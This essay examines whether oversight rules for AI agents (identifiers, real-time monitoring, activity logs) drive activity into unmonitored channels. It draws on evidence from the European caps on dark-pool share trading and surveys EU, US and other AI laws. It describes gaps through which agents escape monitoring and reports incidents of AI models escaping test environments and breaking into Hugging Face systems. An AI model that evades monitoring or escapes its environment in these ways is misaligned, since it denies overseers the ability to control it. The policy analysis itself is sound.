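# Will Oversight of AI Agents Push Activity into Unmonitored Channels?

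## Background: dark pools, AI agents and displacement

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. A monitoring rule is a legal or contractual duty to identify an agent, record its actions, watch it while it runs or report its incidents. These rules reach the agents that someone can observe. They also give some users a reason to run their agents outside monitored channels, and if enough users do, the regulator may learn less about the riskiest activity than it did before the rule.

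A furniture importer might use an AI agent to collect freight quotes, email shipping companies and pay deposits. The agent runs on the servers of the AI company that sells the service. If a rule required that company to log every action the agent takes and give regulators the log on request, the log would include the importer's suppliers, prices and payments. The importer's managers might accept this, or they could rebuild the agent on a server in their own office, where the AI company couldn't log its actions. They would need an open-weight model, which is a model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

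Evidence on how many firms would bother is only starting to come in for agents. Securities regulators have faced a similar question for longer. Large investors often prefer to trade where others cannot see their orders, and several countries have restricted the venues that allow this. Share trades leave records, so researchers could follow where the trading went.

### How a share trade works

On a stock exchange, investors submit orders to buy or sell, and the exchange publishes the best prices and the number of shares available at them. A buyer who accepts the posted selling price trades immediately. Such an exchange is a lit market, a trading venue that shows orders to the public before they trade. Every market participant can act on the displayed information, according to *Where Do Stocks Trade?*, an investor guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees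 US brokers.

Publicly displaying orders is convenient for somebody buying 100 shares but a problem for a pension fund. FINRA's *Can You Swim in a Dark Pool?* gives the example of an institution that wants to sell 500,000 shares. On an exchange, it would probably have to split the sale into a series of smaller trades, and the price would tend to fall as other traders worked out that a large seller was in the market. The average trade on US public markets in July 2009 was under 300 shares, according to *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a consultation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. At that size, the sale would take more than 1,600 trades, giving other traders many chances to notice it.

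Some trading firms profit by detecting large orders and trading ahead of them, a strategy the SEC calls order anticipation. A firm can detect a large buyer by running pattern-recognition software over public data or by sending small "ping" orders to many venues to see what responds. It then buys before the large order is filled. If the price rises, the firm sells its shares at a profit, possibly to the buyer it detected. If the price falls, it can limit its loss by selling to that buyer. If the buyer's average price is five cents a share worse as a result, a purchase of 500,000 shares costs $25,000 more. Order anticipation is not necessarily illegal. The law prohibits trading ahead on information that somebody misappropriated or had a duty to protect, but inferring a large order from public data breaches no such duty.

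A dark pool is a trading venue that does not show orders before they trade, though its operator must report completed trades. An investor's order waits unseen until the pool's computer pairs it with a matching order. Because the pool has no public orders to set a price, it takes one from the lit markets, where orders are visible. This is usually the midpoint between the best public buying and selling prices (Polcyn, 2025, *Patterns of Dark Pool Regulation*). If those are $20.00 and $20.02, both sides trade at $20.01, and each gets a price one cent better than the public quote. This pricing method works only while enough trading stays on the lit markets to produce a reliable price, which is one reason regulators worry about dark pools growing too large.

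Dark pools only partly fit the textbook description of venues for trading large blocks. The SEC found that pools matching mainly small orders executed more than 90% of US dark pool volume in 2009, though many of those orders may have been slices of much larger ones.

Orders in a dark pool are hidden from the public but visible to the pool's operator, which may be an exchange, a bank or broker, or an independent company. Polcyn recounts the case of Pipeline, an American firm that between 2004 and 2010 advertised its pool as anonymous and secure from leaks. Pipeline had set up a subsidiary that used inside knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them, and the SEC brought proceedings against Pipeline.

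The other main way to trade outside an exchange is with a dealer, which buys with its own money or sells from its own holdings rather than matching two customers. Dealers known as wholesalers fill orders for ordinary investors, while single-dealer platforms are aimed mostly at institutions. For its 2010 release, the SEC reviewed eight brokers with large retail businesses and found that they sent nearly all of their customers' market orders to dealers of this kind.

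Off-exchange trading covers all share trading outside registered exchanges, including trades in dark pools and with dealers who fill orders themselves. Since the end of 2024 it has regularly exceeded half of US share volume, according to the SEC's proposal to repeal two market rules, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). Exchanges also accept hidden orders, so dark trading is not limited to off-exchange venues. In the second quarter of 2025, the median exchange executed 30.7% of its stock volume against hidden orders. A trade that moves from a dark pool to an exchange may therefore still involve a hidden order.

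### Public display and the regulator's record

What the public sees before a trade (the price and size of waiting orders) is easily confused with what a regulator can reconstruct afterwards.

Dark pools do not display orders publicly, but regulators still receive records of their activity. Their operators report completed trades to a FINRA facility, and those trades appear on the same public tape as exchange trades. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) also describes a central database that covers dark pools and dealers' books as well as exchanges. It receives a report each time a broker or venue receives, routes, changes, cancels or executes an order. The database therefore includes orders that never became trades, which investigators need when they look for manipulation. It is no longer required to hold customers' names, so officials must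 ask brokers for those separately.

An agent on the importer's office server may leave no public trace and no record with a regulator. Dark pools are therefore an imperfect model of unmonitored agents, which limits how far the market evidence applies to such agents.

Displacement is harder to measure for AI agents than for trades. Researchers can tell where trades went after a restriction because the venues that received them also reported them. Self-hosted agents have no equivalent of the tape, the public record of trades. If a provider's logs show 1,000 fewer tasks after a rule takes effect, those tasks may have ended or may be running on an unmonitored system, and researchers cannot tell which from the logs alone.

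Motives also differ. An investor in a dark pool is mostly hiding trades from competitors, and knows that the regulator can inspect them later. A company that moves its agent onto its own server might be protecting trade secrets, avoiding the cost of compliance or evading the regulator. Market evidence is probably most informative about companies with the first two motives, and much less informative about those with the third.

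### What an AI agent is, and three ways to monitor one

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more it acts directly in the world, pursues long-range goals and operates with little human intervention or instruction. A program that only labels images ranks near the bottom of this scale, well below a language model that can plan and book a holiday. On their account, a language model alone is not yet an agent. It becomes more of one when somebody adds scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, planning steps and access to tools. This complicates regulation because a user can download the model and the scaffolding from different places, in which case no single company has supplied the agent.

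Several parties may be involved with an agent, and each sees a different part of its activity. The developer builds the system, the deployer runs it and serves it to users, and the user gives it instructions. Tool and service providers, such as a bank or a booking site, receive its requests. In the importer's case, the AI company is the deployer and can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while the bank sees only a payment request. Chan and co-authors base their three monitoring measures on this arrangement.

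An agent identifier shows a bank, website or other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. The deployer attaches the identifier, which might be a line of data sent with a payment request or a watermark in an image. Chan and colleagues note that hostile users may easily remove watermarks. A more ambitious version links to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's permissions, safety test results and the people responsible for it. A regulator who hears of a financial scam could then trace a transaction to a particular agent and ask its deployer to investigate or shut it down.

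Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with software, and stopping or flagging the bad ones. The deployer holds this information, and a service provider can run similar checks on the requests it receives. For example, a deployer might pause any payment above a set amount until the user approves it. The method works better for clear violations than for slow or subtle harms, because a person or program has to decide immediately. It also doesn't have to leave a record. By 2024, some cloud companies offered certain customers terms under which they screened for abuse but kept no logs, so a regulator investigating a month later may have nothing to review.

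Activity logs, which are stored records of some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs, fill that gap by letting investigators connect a harm to a particular action or user instruction. Deployers and service providers each keep their own logs. A deployer's log can cover the whole task, while a service provider's, such as a bank's, covers only the agent's dealings with that provider. More detailed logs are more useful, but also more expensive and more intrusive. A full log of what an agent does for a person may amount to a record of that person's affairs, which gives some users a reason to leave monitored channels.

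None of the three measures by itself gives a regulator information. Brokers and exchanges send their order records to a central database, but an agent's records stay with the deployer and the services the agent used until a law or a contract requires someone to share them.

All of this assumes that a deployer runs the agent for the user. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because in 2024 the most capable models were available only through them and because renting a system is often easier than running one. Both reasons weaken as open-weight models improve and become simpler to operate. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper, Chan accepts that users who run their own agents would have to identify, monitor and log them themselves, and that some may choose not to.

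Self-hosting rarely makes an agent invisible to everyone. The importer's bank still receives the payment, and the shipping company still gets the email. But an agent can imitate a person by using a website's ordinary screens, and then the bank's record of the payment doesn't show that an agent made it.

| Activity | What outsiders see beforehand | What a regulator can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
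| Displayed order on a US exchange | Price and size | The order's history, from receipt to execution or cancellation |
| Order in a US dark pool | Nothing public | The same history |
| Order a US dealer fills from its own book | Usually nothing public | The same history |
| Agent on a deployer's servers, with all three measures | An identifier, for the parties allowed to see it | The deployer's logs, if the rule gives access |
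| Open-weight agent on the user's own server | An identifier only if the user adds one | Whatever the user kept, plus traces at the services the agent contacted |

### Four outcomes and the displacement share

When a rule restricts a channel, the activity in it can go four ways. For the importer they look like this:

- It complies. The agent stays with the same AI company, which now logs its actions.
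- It stops. The importer switches the agent off, and a clerk goes back to collecting quotes by hand.
- It moves to another visible channel, say a rival provider that keeps equally good logs at a lower price.
- It moves to a less visible channel, such as the server in the office.

A less visible channel is a provider, protocol, venue or way of operating that the public or the regulator learns less about. Displacement is the movement of activity from a monitored channel to a less visible one because of a rule. A firm's move to its own servers doesn't count if it was going to buy them anyway. A firm can also split its work, leaving routine bookings with the provider and taking sensitive negotiations in-house.

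The displacement share is the fraction of the activity leaving a restricted channel that reappears in less visible channels, instead of stopping or moving to visible ones. Write S for the activity that stops, V for what moves to visible channels and D for what moves to less visible ones:

displacement share = D / (S + V + D)

The formula excludes compliant activity because that activity stays with the provider. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 agent tasks a day before a rule takes effect. Afterwards, 700 of them comply, 120 stop, 100 move to another monitored provider and 80 move to private servers, where they are less visible. The displacement share is therefore 80 of the 300 tasks that stopped or moved, or about 27%.

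The 27% is the share of departing tasks that went to private servers. The rule drove 8% of all activity out of sight. If only 60 tasks had left and 16 of those had gone to private servers, the share would still be 27%, but the loss of visibility would be 1.6% of the original activity. Anyone judging a rule therefore needs both figures. They also need some idea of which tasks moved, because the formula counts a restaurant booking and a fraudulent payment equally, and Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious user could build an agent from separate parts specifically to avoid detection.

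The example also assumes that somebody can tell whether a task stopped or moved to a private server. Suppose the regulator can count the 100 tasks that reached the other monitored provider but knows nothing about the remaining 200. The displacement share could then be anything from zero, if all 200 stopped, to 67%, if all 200 went to private servers. In stock markets, reports of completed trades narrow the corresponding range considerably.

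The measure needs one adjustment for dark pools. A monitoring rule for agents burdens the visible channel, whereas dark-pool restrictions such as the European caps burden a channel that was already less visible, in the hope of sending trades to lit markets. In those cases, the displacement share is the fraction of the departing volume that went to other venues or mechanisms less transparent than lit markets. A high share means that traders found substitutes for the dark pool, but it does not mean that the regulator could no longer observe them.

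## Setting out what a monitoring rule for agents covers

A monitoring rule gives companies a reason to leave only the channels it covers, and companies that leave will probably look for the nearest channel outside its scope. Anyone judging a rule should therefore start by listing whom it binds, what they must record, who can read the records and which activity it doesn't cover.

A rule's scope also limits how much activity it can displace. If a provider handles 1,000 agent tasks a day and a logging duty covers only 50 of them, the duty gives customers a reason to move those 50, although a customer who rebuilds an agent in-house may well move the other tasks too. A regulator could therefore report very little displacement by writing a very narrow rule.

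None of the AI laws described below requires the furniture importer, or the AI company that serves it, to log what the freight agent does. The rules in force in December 2026 deal mostly with developers of the largest models. The European logging duties that apply to ordinary businesses don't start until December 2027.

### The European AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to a monitoring rule for agents, but it has no separate category for them. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in an annex, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review (2026). Booking freight is not on the list, but if the importer had the same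 agent sort job applications for its warehouse, the agent would probably count as high-risk.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It leaves open whether a hiring agent's log must include every email and web request or just the main decisions.

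The Act's word for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority is "deployer". In the hiring example that is the importer, whereas Chan and colleagues use the word for the AI company that runs the agent. "Business user" avoids the clash. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what business users must do:

- They monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk.
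- They report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the authorities.
- They keep the automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them.

The last condition matters for hosted agents because the AI company holds many of the logs. Article 19 of the Act gives the provider a matching duty. The Act also lets banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial law, and it exempts police forces from handing over sensitive operational data.

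These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates.

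Under the amended Act, a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must bring their older systems into line by August 2030 even without such a change. A company could therefore avoid the logging duty for a while by launching its hiring agent in November 2027. It is unclear how long this would last, because developers often replace the models inside agents and a regulator might treat a new model as a significant change.

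Authorities receive the logs only if they ask for them, and which authority can ask depends on who built the system. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order access to such a system, require the company to retain data, and inspect the company's premises. Other businesses that use the system answer to national authorities. If the importer's hiring agent came from OpenAI and ran on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would generally supervise OpenAI while a national authority supervised the importer. Each would see only part of the activity unless they shared information.

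Two narrower European duties already apply. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty could cover the freight agent's emails to a shipping clerk, but it creates no log. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained power to enforce them a year later.

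### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days.

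The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of what can go wrong with an office agent, such as a payment to the wrong company or a leaked customer list, falls well below these thresholds.

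The best-known agent incident of 2026 probably did too. During a test, OpenAI's models got out of a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that they used exposed logins for at least four public services along the way, and argues for a legally required "kill switch". Whitford (2026) pointed out in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that US lawmakers still have to work out how to handle serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. A kill switch might stop such an incident, but it wouldn't by itself leave a record for an investigator.

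New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. Its duties begin in January 2027 and include reporting incidents within 72 hours. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a law that identifies frontier models by the cost and computing power of training them, and a new agency, DIGIT, that monitors incidents and enforces the rules. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that neither state's regulator can halt a model's deployment or require substantive changes to it.

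### The US voluntary framework and rules elsewhere

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" before release. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the White House says it finished the framework on schedule but has not disclosed its contents or reviewers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Because the contents are undisclosed, outsiders can't tell what the framework covers. A developer unsure whether a model is covered might comply unnecessarily or keep the model in-house to avoid the question, and researchers would struggle to tell which it had done.

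Britain has guidance on agents but no dedicated statute. In March 2026 a forum of four British regulators published a paper on agents that calls for auditable records but says it doesn't represent policy. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) argues that the paper treats existing legal frameworks as adequate even though it describes harms they were not built for. The firm did not expect an AI bill in the next legislative programme.

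Private contracts also restrict how companies use agents. Lewis Silkin reports that many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agents at all, even for internal scheduling or invoicing that never touches the buyer's data. A supplier that uses agents despite such a ban has a reason not to disclose them.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, addresses agents directly but is voluntary. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are binding but not specific to agents. They require providers who find customers using a service for illegal activity to act, keep records and report it. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a company running an agent only for its own staff.

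| Rule and start date | Party bound | Activity covered | Record kept | Who can read it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and business users | Listed uses such as hiring and credit; safety components of products | Event logs for at least six months; incident reports | National authorities or the AI Office | Other uses; personal use; older systems without significant redesign |
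| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (August 2025) | Model developers | Risks over the model's whole life | Risk assessments; serious-incident reports | AI Office | Less capable models; companies that only use models |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Public framework; incident reports; internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services; the public, for the framework | Models below 10^26 operations; companies that only use models |
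| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical harms from frontier models | Safety protocols; incident reports | DIGIT | Models below the threshold; companies that only use models |
| US voluntary framework (August 2026) | Developers who take part | "Covered frontier models" before release | Undisclosed | Federal government | Undisclosed |
| China's interim measures (August 2023) | Providers of public generative AI services | Generated content and illegal use | Records and reports of illegal use | Chinese authorities | Organisations that offer no service to the public |

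Most of these rules are about models, but an agent's actions depend just as much on its tools, permissions and instructions. Of the rules in the table, only the European high-risk rules require a log of what a system did in ordinary use.

### Channels the rules leave uncovered

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server can still be covered by the law. If the importer builds its own hiring agent from such a model, the AI Act still treats it as the business user. It probably becomes the provider as well, because the Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. The importer would then have more duties than before, but an authority couldn't enforce them if it never learned of the agent, and a wider legal definition wouldn't help it find out.

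The American state laws have a different problem with open weights, because they bind the developer, who can't see how a model is used once other people download it. Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that incident reporting should therefore cover the whole chain of companies that supply and run an agent. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers built a computer worm that ran on publicly available local models and adapted its strategy as it spread. The experiment shows that a dangerous agent can run without a frontier developer hosting it, but not how often people run such agents.

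Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a similar conclusion from the user's side. Regulation normally assumes that a regulated company knows the risks of its tools and can control them. A company using an agent may not, because its suppliers keep what they know confidential or never noticed the risk, or because the risk appears only when several suppliers' products work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and extend some duties to suppliers. This seems right for hosted agents but helps less with self-hosted ones, whose suppliers may have no continuing contact with the user.

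The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Switching from a French provider to one on another continent therefore does not formally avoid the Act. Enforcement is weaker, though, because the AI Office can enter and search only premises in the EU. If a provider has no office there, the AI Office would have to rely on written requests and the threat of fines. Whether a foreign provider is a less visible channel depends on how well it answers those requests.

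**Developers and models below the thresholds.** A developer that trains a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations has no duties under California's law, however many agents run on the model. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power can't account for agents, and would instead consider an agent's autonomy, setting and tools. A small model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. Their criteria track the danger more closely but are harder to apply. Before releasing a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power went into training it, whereas autonomy and tool access can change every time a customer connects a new service.

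Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting incidents, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. They also warn that there is no agreed standard for what counts as an AI incident. Reports from different companies may therefore not be comparable, and a fall in reports after a rule takes effect could reflect fewer incidents, more activity moving to unmonitored channels, or a change in what companies count.

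The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A parent who has an agent compare schools doesn't have to log or report it. The exemption protects household privacy, and few legislators would want to remove it. It doesn't cover an employee who does company work through a private account, since that use is professional. But the provider may not be able to tell the two kinds of use apart, and the employer may never find out about the private account.

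**Developers' internal use.** AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that major models spend months inside the company before release, partly for safety testing. It also says companies have an incentive to keep them there, because a model that can do the work of software engineers helps its owner more if competitors don't have it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the race to build artificial general intelligence could lead developers to scale back external deployment. A rule that takes effect only on release would strengthen the incentive to keep models internal.

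Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. The argument applies especially well to the US voluntary framework, because access before release gives the government little information about what a developer does with a model it never plans to release.

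Internal use is partly covered, however. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from a policy think tank, describes three regulatory frameworks that require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards. California's summaries are one example. But developers write these reports themselves, and they describe risks in general terms rather than logging what particular agents did. A regulator could receive a reassuring summary every quarter without learning that an internal agent had tried to get around a restriction.

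Two American organisations want to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary incident reports were not enough and asked for mandatory ones, backed by a power to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments.

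### Whether European rules already reach agents in testing

The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic and Google started a dispute about how far the AI Act already covers such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) collects the main positions. The European Commission maintains that it has all the powers it needs. It argues that developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. On that reading, an agent that escapes from a test already falls within the AI Office's remit.

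Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the AI Office can obtain access to a model, run its own evaluations, require changes and, ultimately, restrict or recall a dangerous model. But he thinks it lacks the political backing, money and technical staff to use these powers quickly.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doubts that the law is so clear. The AI Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. A model still in testing has reached neither point, even if it has broken into a real company's systems, and Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin objects that if regulators restrict a model, one of the Act's strongest tools, the developer can reply that it has fixed the problem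 or switched to a different model. He would like regulators to spell out preventive measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has solved a safety problem.

The Commission has the better case that developers have duties during testing, because those duties apply before release. Gori's and Pandit's doubts about enforcement are more persuasive, since the threat of taking a model off the European market does little to deter a developer whose model isn't on it.

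One case suggests that even a clear duty to report may not ensure that a company does so. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but the Commission has acknowledged that the company did not.

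## Measuring where activity goes: the European caps on dark trading

Outsiders have little data on incidents that AI companies fail to report, but European share trading is much better recorded. In March 2018 the EU suspended small dark trades in several hundred shares while allowing them to continue in others. Researchers could therefore track where trading in the affected shares went and compare it with trading in the rest.

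### How the double volume cap worked

European trading venues normally have to show orders to the public before executing them, and a dark pool needs a waiver from that duty. The "reference price" waiver covers pools that take their price from a lit market, and a second waiver covers privately negotiated trades. The double volume cap limited how much of a share's trading could use these two waivers. A venue that used them for more than 4% of all trading in a share over the previous 12 months lost them for that share for six months. If all venues together went above 8%, every venue lost them.

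Suppose investors trade €100 million of a company's shares in a year. If one dark pool handles €5 million of that and the others €1 million between them, only the first pool has to stop. If ten pools handle €900,000 each, none has passed 4%, but their total is 9%, so they all have to stop.

Block trades were exempt from the caps. These were trades above a threshold that ranged from €15,000 to €650,000, depending on how heavily the share traded. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *MiFID II/MiFIR Review Report* (2020), dark pools benefit from prices formed on lit markets without contributing to them. An investor with a small order also has little reason to hide it, since showing it should hardly move the price.

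The cap was part of MiFID II, a package of European market rules that took effect on 3 January 2018. ESMA postponed the first suspensions to 12 March because its trading data were incomplete, and the delay let researchers separate the cap's effects from those of the rest of the package. MiFID II had also banned the private pools that brokers ran for their clients and pushed much of that business towards registered dealers. *Volume Caps Under Scrutiny in MiFID II Review* (Basar, 2019) reported an estimate that these dealers handled about 13% of the European trading open to them, up from less than 1% before the package. Someone comparing 2017 with 2019 might therefore attribute to the cap a shift that mostly had other causes.

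### The alternatives to a dark pool

Traders who lost access to small dark trades could move to a lit market or to one of several mechanisms that show some information before a trade, but less than a lit market does. *Quasi-Dark Trading* (Johann, Putnins and colleagues, 2019) calls these mechanisms quasi-dark.

The periodic auction, which can run many times a day, is the closest to a dark pool. In a common version, orders stay hidden until a buyer and a seller could trade with each other. The operator then opens an auction that lasts about a tenth of a second, publishes the likely price and volume, and lets other traders join before matching the orders. Traders can ask for the midpoint price, as in a dark pool.

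A systematic internaliser is a dealer that regularly fills clients' orders from its own holdings. It must publish quotes for small trades but can fill large ones at other prices. Traders can also negotiate privately with a dealer "over the counter". Or they can wait for the conventional auctions that open and close the trading day, which publish an expected price and volume for several minutes.

Block venues remained fully dark. A fund that had been buying €20,000 of shares at a time could try to combine its orders into one large enough for the exemption, if it could find someone willing to sell that many shares at once.

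### Closing every dark pool in a share

Johann and colleagues studied the 8% cap, which closed all dark pools to small trades in a share. They followed 1,082 shares from 12 European countries between January and May 2018. Small dark-pool trades were suspended in 614 of these shares in March.

Comparing only the suspended shares before and after the ban would have been misleading. Lit markets' part of the trading in those shares fell from 46.5% to 43.9%, which could suggest that the ban drove traders away from lit markets. But it fell further, from 57.9% to 53.7%, in shares that were not suspended. Subtracting the second change from the first, a method known as difference-in-differences, gives lit markets a gain of 1.7 percentage points instead of a loss of 2.5.

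Even that comparison is doubtful, because the suspended companies were smaller on average, were more often British, and already had more of their trading in dark pools. Johann and colleagues estimated how likely each share was to be suspended, given its size, country, stock index, price increments and use of dark pools. They then gave more weight to the unsuspended shares that most resembled suspended ones, and dropped shares whose suspension was almost certain or almost impossible, since those had no good match in the other group. This left 792 shares and reduced the estimated lit-market gain to 1.2 points.

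On the same method, periodic auctions gained 1.3 points, internalisers 0.8 and block venues just over 0.6. Conventional auctions and private deals hardly changed.

As a check, Johann and colleagues used a discontinuity test, which concentrates on shares close to the 8% line. A share with 7.9% of its trading in dark pools should be much like one with 8.1%, except that only the second loses its small dark trades. The test confirmed the gains for periodic auctions and block venues. The estimate for lit markets was similar to before but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the internalisers' gain mostly disappeared. To get enough data for the lit-market estimate, they included shares as far from the line as 4.5% and 11.5%, but gave more weight to those near 8%.

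A third check comes from 24 shares that had gone over the cap but escaped the March suspension because venues had sent ESMA incomplete or wrong data. The ban on their small dark trades began in April instead. If something about heavily dark-traded shares had caused the March changes, trading in these 24 should have changed in March as well. It showed no significant shift between venues until April, when periodic auctions and internalisers gained. The sample is small, but the timing is hard to explain without the ban.

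None of these tests detects traders who left dark pools before the ban. Dark pools handled 5.3% of trading in the suspended shares in the weeks before the ban, down from 7.9% over the preceding year. The two figures come from different data sources, so part of the gap may be an artefact, but Johann and colleagues think traders had begun to adjust. Companies that use AI agents usually get even more notice of a new rule, and a study that starts on the day the rule takes effect could miss much of the move to unmonitored channels.

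### Calculating the displacement share

For the displacement share, every venue less transparent than a lit market counts here as less visible. The gains of periodic auctions, internalisers and block venues add up to 2.7 points. Lit markets gained 1.2. Johann and colleagues found no significant change in total trading, so the amount that stopped can be set at zero:

displacement share = 2.71 / (0 + 1.18 + 2.71) ≈ 70%

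The rounder figures in the paper's introduction, 2.7 points out of 3.7, give 73%.

The assumption that no trades stopped is weaker than it looks. Market shares always add up to 100%, so trades that never happened would show up only as a fall in total trading. Dark pools handled about 5% of that total. If a fifth of their trades had stopped, total trading would have fallen by about 1%, which could easily be lost in ordinary variation.

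The gains also fall short of the dark pools' measured loss. They total about 3.9 points, while small dark trades in the suspended shares fell from 5.25% of trading to zero. Most of the difference probably comes from the weighting, which left out shares that were almost certain to be suspended, and those tended to have the heaviest dark trading. If the missing 1.4 points were real, the displacement share would be between 52%, if they all went to lit markets, and 78%, if they all went to less visible venues.

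A later study with better British data, *Banning Dark Pools* (Neumeier, Gozluklu and colleagues, 2021), fits this range. It used the UK regulator's transaction records for 329 shares, 257 of them suspended. The estimated gains add up to 5.4 points, the same as the dark pools' loss.

| Venue | What it shows before a trade | Johann, weighted comparison | Johann, discontinuity test | Neumeier, UK shares |
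|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit market | Orders at several prices | +1.18 | +0.90* | +1.29 |
| Periodic auction | Likely price and volume, briefly | +1.26 | +0.94 | +1.19 |
| Internaliser | Quotes for small trades | +0.80 | +0.22* | +0.12* |
| Block venue | Nothing | +0.65 | +1.37 | +0.35* |
| Conventional auction | Likely price and volume, for minutes | +0.06* | −0.41* | +1.09 |
| Private deals | No public quotes | −0.04* | +0.51* | +1.38* |

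The figures are changes in percentage points of market share, and an asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the British data, the displacement share is 76% if the opening and closing auctions count as less visible, as Johann and colleagues classify them, and 56% if they count as visible. The large figure for private deals is also uncertain, because Neumeier and colleagues didn't reweight their comparison group of unsuspended shares, which were very different from the suspended shares to begin with. Private deals made up 46% of trading in the unsuspended shares, against 20% in the suspended ones.

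Periodic auctions raise the same problem in the main study. Zhang and Ibikunle (2020), in *Frequent Batch Auctions Under Liquidity Constraints*, object to calling these auctions quasi-dark, because the auctions publish a price and volume before matching orders. Reclassifying them as visible would cut Johann and colleagues' displacement share from 70% to 37%. Calling them visible seems too generous, since a lit market shows orders continuously and at several prices, whereas many periodic auctions show nothing until a match is likely. Still, this one definition changes the result more than any of the statistical choices do. Anyone measuring displacement among AI agents would similarly have to decide, for example, whether a provider that keeps logs for a week instead of six months counts as monitored.

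The ban made most of the affected trading slightly more transparent than it had been in dark pools, even though most of it never reached a lit market. Only the trades that moved to block venues, about a sixth of the total, went somewhere that shows nothing.

### Effects on prices and trading costs

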